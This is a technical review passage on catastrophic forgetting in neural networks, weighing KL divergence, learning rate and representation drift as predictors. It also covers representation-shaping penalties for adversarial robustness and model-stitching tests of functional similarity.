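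One experiment compared reinforcement learning, which rewarded any correct answer, with training on fixed labels, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. Learning rates and training lengths varied, and each method gave about 500 measurements. A curve was fitted to forgetting as a function of each candidate predictor. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

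| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL from the original network, on the new task | 0.96 |
| The same, with the two distributions swapped | 0.93 |
| Total variation, half the summed absolute difference in probabilities | 0.80 |
| Change in activations | 0.52 to 0.55 |
| Change in weights | 0.34 to 0.58 |

In the language models, R² for KL was lower, at 0.71. These R² values measure how well a curve fits the data it was fitted to, not how well it predicts results on new tasks.

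Representation change predicted forgetting much less well than output change did, but still had a non-negligible R² of 0.55. The main problem was that the same change in activations went with different amounts of forgetting under reinforcement learning and training on fixed labels. The study used plain distances between activations, which count a harmless rotation as change. Procrustes distance or a measure limited to directions that the old head uses might have done better.

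The intervention trained networks on labels chosen to keep KL as small as possible. If the original network sees a picture of a 4 and assigns a probability of 0.4 to "4", 0.1 to each of the other four even digits and 0.2 in total to odd digits, the chosen labels are "4" half the time and each other even digit an eighth of the time. This preserves the network's relative preferences among the correct (even) answers. Networks trained on such labels forgot even less than those trained by reinforcement learning. In another test, a model trained to imitate the answers of a reinforcement-learning model had the same trade-off between learning and forgetting as that model. Forgetting therefore seems to depend less on the training algorithm than on the answers the model is trained to give.

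This is better evidence of cause than a correlation, but it doesn't single out KL as the cause. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal changed the labels, and labels closer to the network's existing answers also mean smaller errors at the start of task B, and probably smaller updates and less drift inside the network. In the two-example model, forgetting is proportional to the square of that initial error, so the theory already predicts less forgetting with such labels. Shenfeld and colleagues also tested the KL-minimizing labels only in the toy task.

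*RL's Razor* also examined individual updates and found that those that caused the largest increases in KL tended to point in the direction that raised the loss on the clothing task. This suggests how increasing KL could raise that loss, but the paper acknowledges that it has no mechanistic account of why larger KL shifts disrupt earlier knowledge.

### Replies about KL and training on a model's own answers

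Other researchers have found a weaker relation between KL and forgetting. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 across its models, methods and datasets, and in some cases larger KL went with less forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) computed eight correlations, one for each combination of two language models, two new datasets and two old skills, which ranged from −0.55 to +0.54. Each used only six training methods, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to differ significantly from zero. These results therefore neither confirm nor refute the relation.

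The same work also intervened on KL divergence by adding a penalty that kept a model's outputs close to the original's while it was fine-tuned on invented news stories about changes in the world.

| Model | Maths score: original, fine-tuned, with penalty | News score: original, fine-tuned, with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 37.2, 23.9, 36.2 | 26.4, 44.6, 37.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 49.9, 24.5, 27.6 | 15.5, 40.9, 40.1 |
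| Llama-3.1-8B | 20.9, 14.7, 16.1 | 20.1, 35.1, 33.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 79.7, 71.9, 70.3 | 16.3, 35.4, 30.8 |

The penalty prevented nearly all the forgetting of mathematics in one of the four models, but that model also gained about 40% less on the news task. In the other three, the penalty helped slightly or not at all. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) offers a likely reason. A penalty computed on new-task inputs can prevent forgetting only if those inputs are similar enough to the old ones, and news stories are not much like mathematics problems.

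*Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) found a similar problem with another measure of change, the distance between the states a model passes through while generating answers before and after training. In a small experiment, two training methods moved the model almost the same distance (0.01093 and 0.01092), but it retained 83% of its earlier performance with one and 95% with the other. Some later theory, such as *Denser ≠ Better* (2026), nevertheless assumes the relation with KL.

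Researchers also disagree about why reinforcement learning changes outputs less. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal attribute this to training on the model's own answers rather than answers from elsewhere. They compared four methods, and the two that used the model's own answers caused less forgetting than the two that didn't, whether or not the method also penalized wrong answers.

The strongest challenge comes from Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026). In *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, they trained small language models to imitate larger ones, varying the learning rate separately from whether the small or the large model wrote the training text. Average scores on seven tests of older skills changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower learning rate, but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at a rate five times higher. The source of the text made much less difference, and across a further series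 of learning rates, models trained on the larger model's text usually forgot slightly less.

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, reached a similar conclusion about supervised fine-tuning. In one comparison, a lower learning rate with smaller batches reduced the new-task score by 1.03 points but kept old-task performance 9.27 points higher. On a problem where earlier work had found severe forgetting, fine-tuning with different training settings matched reinforcement learning on the new task with almost no loss of earlier skills.

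The two results make it less likely that training on the model's own answers is essential for reducing forgetting. They don't refute KL as a predictor, because a lower learning rate probably also keeps a model's outputs closer to the original. To separate KL from the learning rate, one could train models at several learning rates, stop each at the same KL and new-task accuracy, and check whether they still forget different amounts.

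### Penalties that hold old features in place

A more direct way to test the role of drift is to penalize it. A typical feature-preserving penalty changes the loss on task B to

$$L=L_B+\lambda\sum_x\lVert h(x)-h_A(x)\rVert^2$$

where h(x) is the current representation of input x, h_A(x) is its representation at the end of task A, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *RL's Razor* cites methods by Jung, Hou and Dhar, each with colleagues, that aim to preserve features, but it did not test them.

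Such a penalty may reduce forgetting only because it stops the network from learning task B, so the reduction doesn't show that drift was the cause. The two-example model gives an extreme case with a penalty on the weights. Suppose the overlap is 0.5, the targets are opposite, and the loss is the squared error on task B plus the squared change in the weights. The penalty cuts forgetting from 0.56 to 0.14, but the output on task B is then −0.25 instead of the target of −1. Stopping ordinary training halfway would give exactly the same weights, so in this case the penalty is no better than learning less.

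A feature penalty may do more than reduce drift. If it is computed on stored task-A images, it gives the network fresh training signals from the old task, much as replay does. It also changes the direction of each update and may steer the weights away from directions in which task A's loss rises steeply. Any of these effects could reduce forgetting along with drift.

Si and Qin's drift penalty, described earlier, barely changed accuracy on the first task, but replay had already prevented most of the forgetting. A much better test of whether drift causes forgetting would repeat the experiment without replay, freeze the first task's head, and compare networks with matched accuracy on the second task. Control networks could receive an equally strong penalty on drift in directions that the head ignores. If forgetting fell only when the penalty covered the directions that the head uses, drift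 in those directions would be the likely cause.

### Imposing a spectrum to resist attacks

Research on adversarial robustness has more often imposed particular structures on representations. Nassar, Sokol and colleagues (*On 1/n neural representation and robustness*, 2020) started from recordings of about 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex. The variance of the nth principal component of the neurons' responses to photographs is roughly proportional to 1/n, so the 20th component has about half the variance of the 10th.

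They added a penalty that pushed a network's hidden layer towards this pattern from the 10th component onward. If λₙ is the variance of component n, γₙ is the target and N is the number of units, the penalty is

$$\frac{\beta}{N}\sum_{n\ge 10}\left[\left(\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)^2+\max\left(0,\frac{\lambda_n}{\gamma_n}-1\right)\right]$$

where β sets its strength. The second term adds an extra cost when the variance is too high, because theory suggests that a spectrum that falls too slowly makes the representation change abruptly with small changes in the input. A component with twice its target variance adds 2 to the sum, while one with half its target adds 0.25.

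On MNIST, a network with one hidden layer became significantly more robust to two common attacks without training on adversarial images. In deeper networks, the middle layers also mattered. When Nassar and colleagues forced the second of three hidden layers to have equal variance in every direction, the networks became much less robust. Imposing the 1/n pattern on the last hidden layer did not prevent this in a fully connected network, though it did help a convolutional one.

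This is good evidence that changing the structure of a representation can change robustness, at least on a simple dataset, but it is not evidence about similarity between networks. A spectrum gives the variance in each component but not how the images are arranged along that component. In the CKA formula, the spectra of the two representations determine the denominator, while the numerator depends on whether the same inputs vary together in both. Two networks could therefore each have a perfect 1/n spectrum while the CKA between them is close to zero. The penalty may also work by making the network's responses smoother, as the theory suggests.

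### Replacing the mouse brain with pixels

A penalty based on a mouse's visual cortex does target similarity. In 2019, Li and colleagues (not the group that varied shared training data) trained image classifiers so that pairs of photographs that evoked similar activity in the cortex also had similar representations in the network. The penalty was

$$L_{\text{sim}}=\sum_{i\ne j}\big(\text{arctanh}\,S_{ij}^{\text{network}}-\text{arctanh}\,S_{ij}^{\text{brain}}\big)^2$$

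where each S is the cosine similarity between the responses to images i and j, and the arctanh function gives more weight to differences near 1 and −1. A model fitted to the recordings supplied the brain similarities, since the recordings themselves were noisy. The networks became more robust, which might suggest that resembling a brain protects them.

Attias, Pehlevan and Obeid (2024), in *Pixel-Based Similarities as an Alternative to Neural Data*, found that the brain similarities correlated at 0.83 with the similarities of the images' raw pixels. They therefore replaced the brain data with pixel similarity and kept the rest of the penalty. This made the networks somewhat more robust to random noise and to one kind of attack, but not to attacks transferred from another network.

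A cruder version worked better. They rounded pixel similarities above a threshold, usually 0.8, to 1, those below −0.8 to −1, and the rest to 0. Networks trained with these targets were about as robust as those trained on the brain data, including against transferred attacks. Neither penalty helped against an attack called SimBA.

The original penalty made networks more brain-like by its own measure and improved their robustness, but the improvement didn't require anything specific to a brain. Attias and colleagues found that most of the effect occurred in the first convolutional layer, which treated very similar images as small variations of one another. The penalty protected mainly against fine-grained changes to an image. A study of forgetting could include the same kind of control by pulling representations towards a target that has similar simple statistics but no connection with task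 A.

### What model stitching adds

Model stitching tests whether one network's later layers can use the output of another's early layers, which a similarity score does not test. Restoring the late stages of a network that has forgotten is a form of stitching, since it joins early stages from after task B to late stages from before it, but without the usual trained connection.

The result depends on how one trains the connection. Athanasiadis, Karmush and Felsberg (2026), in *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching*, distinguish three common goals:

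- The combined network gives the correct labels.
- It reproduces the second network's own answers.
- The connection reproduces the second network's activations at the joining point.

The first two can be too lenient, because the connection may produce the right output in an unusual way. The last can be too strict, because it also penalizes differences in directions that the later layers don't use.

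Successful stitching doesn't prove that two networks work alike. Athanasiadis and colleagues cite experiments in which networks that relied on different visual cues for the same task could still be stitched together. They propose training the connection between the networks on images altered so that the first network represents them almost exactly as it does the originals. If the second network responds differently to the altered images, the connection works less well on unaltered ones. By this stricter test, robust and ordinary networks were less alike than earlier stitching experiments had suggested.

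High similarity doesn't guarantee that one network can use another's activations. Cárdenas Piepereit (2026), in *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models*, trained a translation between the activations of the two language models in each of four pairs. In three pairs, the translated activation for a question was closest to the correct one of 20 candidates at least 45% of the time, compared with 5% by chance. The fourth pair did no better than chance. Inserting translated activations into the second model while it generated an answer had a significant effect on its output in only one of the three successful pairs. With just 30 trials per pair, the study could have missed smaller effects.

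Stitching is easier to interpret when it connects the same network before and after task B, because the old head is a fixed test. *Lost or Hidden?* made this kind of connection with a linear map, which restored most of the lost accuracy. A connection trained on the correct labels would need a control network that had never trained on task A, just as a linear probe does.
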